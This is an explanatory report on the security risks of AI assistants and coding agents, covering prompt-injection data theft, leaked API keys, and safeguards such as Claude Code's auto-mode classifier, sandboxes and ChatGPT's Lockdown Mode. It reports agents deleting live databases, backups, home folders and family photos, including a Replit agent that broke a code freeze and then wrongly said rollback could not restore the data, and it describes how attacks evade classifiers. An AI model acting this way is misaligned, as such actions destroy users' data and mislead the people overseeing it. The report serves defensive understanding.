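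A shop owner who uploads 2,000 customers' names, email addresses and orders has more to lose. A thief wouldn't have targeted the shop specifically, and the customers would mostly face extra phishing. In Europe the owner would have to record the breach and perhaps report it to the data protection authority. If all this cost $5,000, then at a 1 in 30,000 chance per year, complete protection would be worth 17 cents a year, or 20 seconds of the owner's time at $30 an hour.

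Turning off the network takes about a minute, once, and the losses it prevents make up for that time in three years, or sooner if the customers' losses count too. Charts of monthly sales rarely need new software. Deleting the columns with names and addresses before uploading is even better, because a sales chart needs only the dates and amounts.

Outsiders may not know that an adviser is working on a particular merger, but they know which firms advise on mergers, and the adviser's email address is easy to find. Google's advertising tools can target ads at particular email addresses, which Luz says would make his attack precise. Many merger documents also come from the other side, so the adviser will routinely ask an assistant to summarise files written by someone with opposing interests.

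An attacker with a specific target can also keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The guesses in the table give an expected loss of $500 a year, enough to pay for more than 16 hours of precautions at $30 an hour. An adviser's time costs more than $30 an hour, but the necessary precautions take only minutes.

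Fireworks lost copies of stored conversations in a break-in that involved no prompt injection, and no network setting would protect a merger document from a similar break-in. The client may also have forbidden uploads to outside companies, so the adviser should keep the document out of the assistant unless they have asked and the client allows it.

### Which safeguards are worth using

Turning off network access is the best setting for most private files. Charts and summaries don't need it, and turning it off blocks the upload that Rehberger used. Anthropic's assurance that no data can then leave the sandbox is too strong to rely on for merger documents, because researchers got data out of ChatGPT's closed sandbox twice in 2026. However, an attacker would first have to find a new flaw.

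Anthropic now treats each approved address on an allowlist as permission to use everything the address offers, including uploads to other people's accounts, so an allowlist protects less than its name suggests. Rehberger thinks other addresses on the list might allow similar attacks. GitHub is an obvious candidate because people use it to publish files.

The list of allowed addresses still helps somewhat, because it stops a thief from sending files to his own server and makes him use an account that Anthropic or GitHub can close. A firm that adds its own addresses should ask whether a stranger could receive files there. Anthropic describes custom addresses as additions to the standard list, so adding them won't remove api.anthropic.com.

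Anthropic recommends watching Claude while it works and stopping it if it uses data unexpectedly. This is the weakest safeguard because an upload takes seconds, most people who want a chart can't read the code, and nothing was visible in the Check Point demonstration. It also costs the most. Someone who runs two tasks a week and watches each for two minutes spends about three and a half hours a year, worth over $100 at $30 an hour. Anthropic also runs a classifier that stops Claude's code when it detects an injection, which requires no attention from the user.

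Leaving out a file or connector works against any route an attacker finds, including ones not yet discovered. Often the user can just remove a few columns or pages from a file. They can also connect a mailbox for a task and disconnect it afterwards, which takes perhaps a minute each time. People who ask an assistant about their mail every day will find this tiresome. For them, ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts, is a reasonable compromise. However, Check Point's demonstration only required reading the mail, which a user might well approve without checking closely.

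## Secrets leaked and data deleted by agents' own mistakes

Agents also cause losses when nobody is attacking. Even if a user has nothing worth stealing, a coding agent can copy a password into code that the user then publishes, or delete a folder it should have left alone.

### How a key ends up in public code

Suppose the freelance developer asks her coding agent to add a chatbot to a website. The agent writes code that calls OpenAI, but the code fails because it has no API key, so she pastes hers into the conversation. The agent writes the key into the program itself because that is the quickest way to make the code work. Later she asks it to put the project on GitHub, and it uploads every file. If the project is public, anyone can read the key, and a thief who finds it can spend her money.

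Configuration files leak in the same way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need a credential and 53% rely on a fixed key or token. According to GitGuardian (2026), popular set-up guides often tell people to type the key directly into the configuration file. If that file is in the project folder, it can be published with the rest of the project. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked.

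Secrets can leak without appearing in the code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills that print credentials into the agent's conversation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists a report by Glow Security that coding agents had leaked developers' screenshots to public GitHub. A screenshot can include a key that a program searching text won't find.

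### What GitGuardian counted in 2025

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. That is 34% more secrets than in 2024, and more than one for each of the 22.8 million developers active on public GitHub that year. The increase came mainly from people publishing more code, since commits grew by 43% while the rate of leaks fell slightly, from about 16 secrets per 1,000 commits to 15.

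The number of leaked keys for AI services grew much faster, by 81% to 1,275,105. GitHub blocks uploads that contain some common kinds of key, but it takes time to add keys from new companies. For example, GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Some of the growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI keys that year.

GitGuardian also reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as for humans. The twofold difference in the yearly figures therefore describes the middle of 2025 better than the end of it. The yearly and monthly figures are also inconsistent, because an average of 3.2% can't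 be higher than the worst month's 3.1%, and GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference.

Even the August gap may not be caused by the agent. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners may be more likely to use an agent, and less likely to know that a key doesn't belong in code. GitGuardian compared commits rather than people, so it can't separate the effect of the agent from that of inexperience. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits, so its leak rate per line may have been close to the human rate. Some "human" commits probably involved an agent too, since GitGuardian can recognise only agent commits that carry a label.

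The fall in the autumn is some evidence that inexperience isn't the whole explanation, because Claude Code was spreading quickly then and presumably still gaining beginners. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. A study that followed the same developers before and after they started using an agent would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one.

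GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits when the problem looks large, but academic studies confirm that leaks are common. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* cites a study that found 142,479 passwords in 64,045 GitHub repositories and a survey in which 30.3% of developers had encountered a leak. Neither measures how much AI tools contribute to leaks.

Many owners never cancel a leaked secret. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it first found them:

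| Year of the leak | Still working when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

GitGuardian counts exposed secrets and gives no overall figure for the harm that followed. It estimates that about 10% of working secrets could do little damage, for example because they open only a test system. The secrets that still work after four years are probably the ones that thieves left alone, because an owner who gets a surprise bill usually cancels the key.

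The worst leaks tend to involve someone's employer or client. After OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that its users had made public. One of them gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an app with Replit's AI agent. During the project he declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent deleted his live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A reference in *SNARE* (2026) gives the loss as 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

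The agent then claimed that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and in posts reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that the rollback had worked. Someone who trusted the agent might have given up, or started again and overwritten the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. That weekend the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback feature and introduced a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate, according to NDTV. Separating the databases matters most, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

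### Deletions in 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

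The agent had been working on a problem in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent's token worked on both the test and live systems, and that Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so they were lost too. By Crane's account, the newest backup he could use was three months old. The outage lasted 30 hours, and Crane's staff began to rebuild the records by hand. Railway later recovered the data.

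The best-known case on a personal computer happened on 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, was using the model's Sol version in Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), the agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a clean-up before he stopped it.

OpenAI investigated "a handful" of similar reports. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the usual cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The model tried to point $HOME, which stores the location of the user's home folder, at a temporary folder to work in, but it made a mistake and deleted the real home folder instead of the temporary one. This mostly happened to people who had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox. OpenAI said it was adding safeguards.

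Two other developers had similar trouble with the same model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Joey Kudish's agent finished its job, then began a clean-up he hadn't asked for and deleted files from his home folder. Bruno Lemos's agent ran tests that emptied the tables of a live database.

*AI apologizes for deleting family photos*, aggregoctt's repost of a news story, reports that Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and it deleted 15 years of family photos.

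| Who | What the agent deleted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | Live database | Recovered it with Replit's rollback |
| PocketOS | Live database and its backups | 30-hour outage; Railway recovered the data |
| Shumer | Most of his home folder | Unclear |
| Kudish | Files in his home folder | Restored them from backups |
| Lemos | Tables in a live database | Unclear |
| Davidov's wife | 15 years of photos | Recovered them through iCloud |

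Four of the six got their data back because a copy survived somewhere. Most people shouldn't count on the kind of help PocketOS got, because Crane's post had attracted a lot of attention. A hobbyist with the same problem might have waited much longer for an engineer to look.

### Why deletion belongs in the threat model

Thieves leave most people alone because robbing them isn't profitable, but that doesn't protect people from an agent's mistakes. An agent can delete irreplaceable family photos as easily as it can delete a company's database.

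Developers also have to divide their time and money for security between preventing theft and preventing deletion. The freelance developer's expected loss from a secret stolen through an injected web page came out at about 5 cents a year. Suppose she also has a 1 in 200 chance each year that her agent destroys work that would take her 40 hours to redo (both figures are invented). At $30 an hour, that risk costs her $6 a year, more than a hundred times as much. If she has one free hour for security, she should spend it on backups first.

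It is hard to say how often agents leak secrets or delete data by mistake. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks such as deleting, adding and moving files. In the worst result, an agent modified unrelated files in 21.5% of cases. Most such changes would be a nuisance rather than a disaster, but they aren't extremely rare.

### Counting mistakes against attacks

Two studies collected enough cases to compare mistakes with attacks, and they disagree about which is more common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed an injected instruction in 21. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records from news reports, security advisories and other sources. Among the cases where a generative AI agent acted and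 somebody was actually harmed, 44 were attacks and 34 had no attacker.

Much of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. About 70% of the reports in the first study are complaints that people filed on GitHub, often after their own agent had deleted something. Kumar and colleagues drew heavily on security researchers and vendors, who look for attacks. People also tend to notice deletions. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, 83% realised at once, whereas someone whose agent leaks a password may never find out.

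Neither study can measure how likely a mistake or an attack is, because nobody knows how many people used agents without trouble. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They count a malware campaign as one record, so a single attack may have hurt thousands of people, while a deletion usually hurts one person or company. The studies do show that mistakes regularly cause real losses. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in only 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports.

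News-based databases are even less reliable for counting incidents. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), also summarized by an AI, records GitGuardian's study as an incident.

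### Backups the agent cannot reach

Telling an agent not to delete things is a weak safeguard. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model didn't follow its user's instructions. Sometimes the model ignored them, and sometimes the software had dropped them when it shortened a long conversation. An OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails even though she had told it to wait for approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she blamed this kind of shortening.

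Backups let users recover deleted data whatever the reason for the mistake, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. An agent with full access can delete files on an external drive that stays plugged in. It is safer to connect the drive only while making a backup, or to use an online backup service that the agent isn't logged in to.

A cloud-synced folder protects files less than it seems to, because the service also syncs deletions. Many services keep deleted files for a while, so an owner who notices in time may be able to recover them. The photos in Davidov's case were recovered through iCloud, but Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that destroyed irreplaceable documents stored there.

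Git, which programmers often treat as a backup, doesn't save files they haven't told it to track or changes they haven't committed. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete. Regularly uploading the project to GitHub protects against that deletion, though the agent may have permission to change the GitHub copy too.

In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, 40% of users permanently lost some or all of the affected data, and another 29% recovered it only with substantial effort. Untested backups can also fail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists a 2026 case in which an agent reportedly deleted a television show's entire edit weeks before release, and the team had to redo it because of a backup failure. Restoring one file from backup every few months takes a couple of minutes and would catch most backup failures.

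Suppose a family would pay $5,000 to get its photos back, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting them each year. Protecting the photos from the agent alone would be worth $5 a year, which may not cover the price of a backup drive. But the drive also protects against theft, ransomware and disk failure. If the chance of losing the photos from all causes is 1 in 50 a year, the backup is worth $100 a year. Unlike most precautions for AI users, it gets most of its value from protecting against risks unrelated to AI.

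Zhong and colleagues also built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. YoloFS is a research system for Linux, so most people can't use it yet.

### Keeping test and live data apart

Keeping live data out of the agent's reach would have prevented Lemos's loss and those at Replit and PocketOS. The separation has to cover credentials as well as databases. PocketOS already had a staging system, but the agent's token gave it access to the live one.

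The test credentials that the freelance developer might spend half an hour setting up for each project therefore protect against deletion as well as theft. She should fill the test database with made-up records, because leaking a copy of the client's real customer records would be just as bad as leaking the originals. If a task needs the live database, she can give the agent a read-only login.

A hobbyist who wants an agent to sort ten years of photos can similarly copy them into a new folder, let the agent work on the copy, and delete the originals only after checking the result. This takes a few minutes of work and enough disk space for a second set.

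### Scanning for secrets before publishing

A secret scanner checks code for text that looks like a key and can stop the upload if it finds any. GitGuardian makes one called ggshield, and GitHub runs its own check on uploads. GitGuardian partly credits GitHub's check with keeping the number of secrets per repository stable, even though that check competes with its own product.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that secret scanners examine stored files, so they can miss a key that an agent leaks in output nobody saves. Scanning is also easy to neglect on private projects, where people are less careful. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The Nx thieves made thousands of private repositories public, so private code needs scanning as well.

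Suppose the freelance developer has a 1 in 10 chance each year of publishing a working AI key, thieves use 1 in 20 such keys, and a theft would cost her $1,700. A scanner that stopped half of these leaks would save her about $4 a year, which she earns in eight minutes. If she has already set a $50 spending limit on the key, the scanner would save her only about 13 cents a year. The limit should therefore come first, and the scanner is then mainly useful for credentials that can't have one, such as the password to a client's database.

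If a secret leaks, the owner has to cancel it, because deleting it from the code leaves a copy in Git's history. GitGuardian emailed 2.5 million free warnings to people who had published secrets in 2025. Judging by how many old secrets still work, many recipients miss these emails or put off acting on them, sometimes because a live product depends on the key. Anyone who gets a warning should go directly to the key provider's website to replace the key, since the email could be phishing.

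## Default safeguards in Claude Code and Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

Many people never change a product's settings, so their protection depends heavily on the defaults. In 2026 Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's requests for approval with an automatic check, and made that the default for nearly everyone. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a strict optional setting, Lockdown Mode, and said most people didn't need it.

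### Why people stopped reading the requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative". Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to each request, a problem that security people call approval fatigue.

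Anthropic's usage data showed people approving about 93% of permission requests, and 97% in a later count. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands. A study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

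The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The artificial environment is a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, since it was just as artificial at the start.

Many users turn off Claude Code's permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, problems with user review contributed to 105. The agent had blanket approval in 80 of these, and the request gave the user too little information to judge in 31. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

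For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on factors such as trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The paper warns that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a developer may keep approving out of fatigue.

People seem to do better when they face fewer decisions and can understand them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging by Yan's figures, participants who approved each action separately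 blocked about 60% of those seven. They had little time to get tired, since they saw only 18 requests, and each came with a description of the action.

Yan also let some participants set standing rules, such as "never" for spending money. These participants blocked only about 40%, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Automatic review by a model blocked about 54%, which in this study was no better than asking people every time.

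### Fewer requests inside a sandbox

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's optional sandbox in October 2025 (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). The sandbox limits the damage commands can do, so Claude Code can run most of them inside it without asking the user for permission.

Anthropic says the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. A developer who used to get 50 requests a day would get eight. If each took her five seconds, she would use up the five minutes a year from the earlier example on the eighth day instead of the second. She would still have good reason to stop reading the requests.

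Someone whose work constantly needs the network would gain less from sandboxing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. This is probably a large part of why the sandbox is still off by default.

### How auto mode decides

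In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to approve actions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that the mode launched in March for Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it first. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on other plans too, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

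The classifier doesn't check everything. Claude Code can read files and edit them inside the project without its approval. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the disk go through these steps:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A hijacked agent therefore can't argue its case, and instructions planted in a document don't reach the classifier directly.
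2. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking.
3. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the action more carefully and may allow it after all.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

A separate check scans what the agent reads. If some text looks like a prompt injection, the check adds a warning for the agent.

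The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it is relevant to the task. If someone asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project) and it starts deleting branches from the shared server, the classifier should stop it, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on, so it may block uploads to a company's own storage until an administrator adds that storage to the trusted list.

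Some safeguards don't depend on the classifier's judgement. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores a user's existing rules if they would allow almost any command. It also asks before running a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, even in the mode that skips other permission requests, though users of that mode can turn this check off.

### What the published error rates measure

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
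|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes by agents at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Simulated data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research | Not published | 12%, then 7% after fixes |
| Prompt injections by Trajectory Labs | 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 0% |
| Outside test with ambiguous requests | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The 52 real mistakes are actions an Anthropic employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

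Anthropic accepted some of these misses to avoid interrupting people. The quick decision alone missed only 6.6% of the real mistakes, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. Adding the more careful step cut blocks of harmless actions to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Some users might prefer the quick decision alone, since a blocked harmless action usually requires just one retry, but Anthropic doesn't offer that setting.

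Auto mode did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they refused only six that it allowed. Having both check every command would have caught 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so human approval of this kind adds almost nothing to auto mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as serious as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may use auto mode for different work.

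The prompt injection result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run the evaluation, which found that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when the models ran with no checks, so almost all the resistance came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% in similar scenarios, and an attacker who adapted to the newer models could succeed more often.

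The 81% comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises an outside study of server-administration tasks. The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, and many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. An ordinary developer would probably see a much lower rate, but the result shows that an agent in auto mode can do serious damage by editing files it has permission to edit.

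### Is a filter good enough?

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He describes a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run a second program before the tests. That program steals all the data it can reach, but running it looks like an ordinary set-up step to a classifier. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would prefer agents that can't reach anything harmful.

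Anthropic itself describes auto mode, a filter, as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". But the sandbox is off by default, so a developer who installs Claude Code and changes nothing gets only the filter, and her main remaining protection is the model's own judgement.

Anthropic said earlier that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but it justifies the new default by arguing that few people do this. It still recommends reviewing important changes to live systems by hand, and a careful user can switch back to Manual mode.

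The risk from missed attacks depends on the attacker. If each attack has an independent 7% chance of getting past auto mode, someone who tries ten different attacks on the same person has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A scalable attacker usually doesn't try that many times on one person, so a filter that stops nine attacks in ten removes most of the risk for most people. It helps much less when an attacker has singled out a particular package maintainer.

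An agent's mistakes are a simpler case, because the agent isn't searching for a way past the filter. The freelance developer's expected loss from her agent destroying 40 hours of work was $6 a year. If auto mode catches 83% of such mistakes, it saves her about $5 a year. It also saves her about 16 hours a year, worth $480 at $30 an hour, because she doesn't have to approve 50 requests a day for 230 working days. Her main benefit is the time saved, which will keep people using the safeguard.

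A filter is weakest when the user has unknowingly asked for the attack. The Anthropic employee who pasted a colleague's prompt had technically told Claude to send the credentials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could reliably stop this. It has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request, but this works only if the classifier recognises that a command would send them.

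### Codex blocks the network by default

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox on the user's machine with the network off, and lets them write only in the project folder and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent can work within these limits without asking, but it asks when a command needs the network or has to change a file somewhere else. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same principle for the company's own staff, with everyday actions kept easy and riskier ones stopped for review.

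The hosted version of Codex got internet access in June 2025, also off by default, as Willison reported at the time. Web search in Codex normally returns stored copies of pages instead of opening live ones, so an attacker can't easily get the agent to read a new page or receive data through the URLs it requests.

This default would have stopped some attacks that rely on the agent sending data out, but it helps less against malicious packages. Installing a package requires the network, so Codex asks for approval, but the developer can't judge the request any better than she could have with Nx. If she approves, the package's install script can probably use the connection too.

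The sandbox also doesn't protect people who turn it off. Most of the users whose home folders Codex deleted in July 2026 had given it full access without the sandbox. In the Trajectory Labs test, 19% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.8% succeeded when a second model reviewed its requests. Both set-ups included a browser, so the results don't show how much the network block helps. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer.

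Neither product's approval system covers what happens when a project opens. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that once a user trusts a repository in Codex or Claude Code, the repository's code can run before the user types anything.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, initially for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) described it as a setting for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and as "not necessary for most users".

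Unlike a filter, Lockdown Mode doesn't try to recognise attacks. It closes the routes by which stolen data could leave, whatever the model decides to do. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, its help page, lists the changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not fetch or show them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
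| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download any for data analysis, but the user can still upload them |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |

Images are on the list because ChatGPT has to request a web address to show one, and an attacker can hide stolen text in that address.

A hidden instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer in Lockdown Mode. Willison (2026) nevertheless wrote that the design "looks really good to me". It removes the ability to send data out, one of the three parts of his lethal trifecta.

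OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent data leaks. The mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, so it might not have stopped the DNS leak that Check Point found in the code sandbox. It probably would have helped with Check Point's other demonstration, which read the victim's connected Gmail, because it removes most live access to connected apps for personal accounts.

Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that in organisations that manage their own workspace, administrators can choose which apps and actions to allow, because many companies need their apps. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to post or send anything that an outsider might see. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a security team that uses both products has to restrict that access separately.

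### Who should use it, and what it costs them

Since June 2026, Lockdown Mode has been available to people with personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that buy ChatGPT Business online. Before that, eligibility depended more on a customer's plan than on their risk, so an executive at a large company could use it but a freelance journalist with a personal account could not. OpenAI's help page now recommends it for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, a much larger group than executives and security teams.

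For most people, Lockdown Mode still isn't worth the inconvenience. It wouldn't have helped the victims of the Nx malware, ClawHavoc, the OpenCode theft or the tampered Claude Code extension, because none of those thieves needed to get data out of ChatGPT. If someone uses deep research once a week for work that would take half an hour by hand, giving it up would add 26 hours of work a year. At $30 an hour, that is $780, compared with an expected loss of 17 cents a year for the shop owner with the customer list.

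The adviser with the merger document had an expected loss of $500 a year, so even for them, giving up deep research completely could cost more than it saves. They can still use it sometimes by leaving Lockdown Mode on and turning it off for single chats about public information, which takes a couple of clicks. However, Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so an unprotected chat may still be able to use memories from protected ones. The adviser should also turn memory off, and keep the document out of ChatGPT if the client hasn't allowed it.

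Apple introduced a Lockdown Mode for iPhones in 2022, also for the few people likely to face sophisticated targeted attacks. It blocks most types of message attachment and some web features, because spyware makers have used these to break into phones. Apple's version mainly makes it harder for attackers to get into a device, while OpenAI's limits how data can get out of ChatGPT. Neither company appears to have published how many people use its version, so it is hard to tell whether the people at risk turn it on.

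### An administrator at a small firm

Dividing people into "most users" and a few prominent ones leaves out many who are valuable to attackers because of their access. For example, the only administrator at a 20-person firm isn't prominent, but her laptop may have credentials for the firm's email, payroll and cloud storage. A criminal who had never heard of her would quickly notice her in an inventory like the one the tampered extension collected.

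Neither company's defaults fit her well. If the firm has a Claude Team plan, its new Claude Code sessions switched to auto mode one week after Anthropic announced the change, unless she had already set a default. Anthropic gave Enterprise customers, who are more likely to have a security team, extra time to review the change. The firm can now get Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, but she has to know it exists.

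Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that an attack or a mistake by her agent causes the firm a $50,000 loss (both figures are invented). The expected loss is $100 a year, or more than three hours of her time at $30 an hour, which is enough to justify setting up the Claude Code sandbox. If auto mode already removes 89% of the risk, the sandbox can save at most $11 a year, or about 22 minutes of her time. The sandbox becomes much more valuable if an attacker targets her firm and keeps trying, because the 89% would no longer hold. She can also run her agent from an account without the payroll and cloud credentials, which would limit the damage from either an attack or a mistake.

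OpenAI shows everyone "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex, including network access for Codex. The labels explain the danger but leave the decision to the user, so people may learn to ignore them as they ignored Claude Code's permission requests.

### Making a strict safeguard the default

Auto mode went from a preview for some Team customers to the default in less than five months. It spread quickly because it replaced annoying permission prompts, and Anthropic could show that it caught more than the users who had been answering them. Lockdown Mode is less appealing because it removes features people like to prevent a kind of data theft that no ordinary user is known to have suffered.

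A strict rule can still become the default if it causes users little inconvenience. Codex limits everyone to stored web pages by default, a restriction similar to the one Lockdown Mode applies in ChatGPT. This is less of a problem for programmers, who can usually work from a stored copy of a manual, than for ChatGPT users, who often want today's news or prices.

Claude Cowork also gives people a boundary by default, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user selects. The user can also let Cowork change files in a folder but not delete them, which would probably have saved the Davidov family's photos. In late October 2026 Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published tests cover only Claude Code, so it is less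 certain how well the classifier judges work in the other apps.

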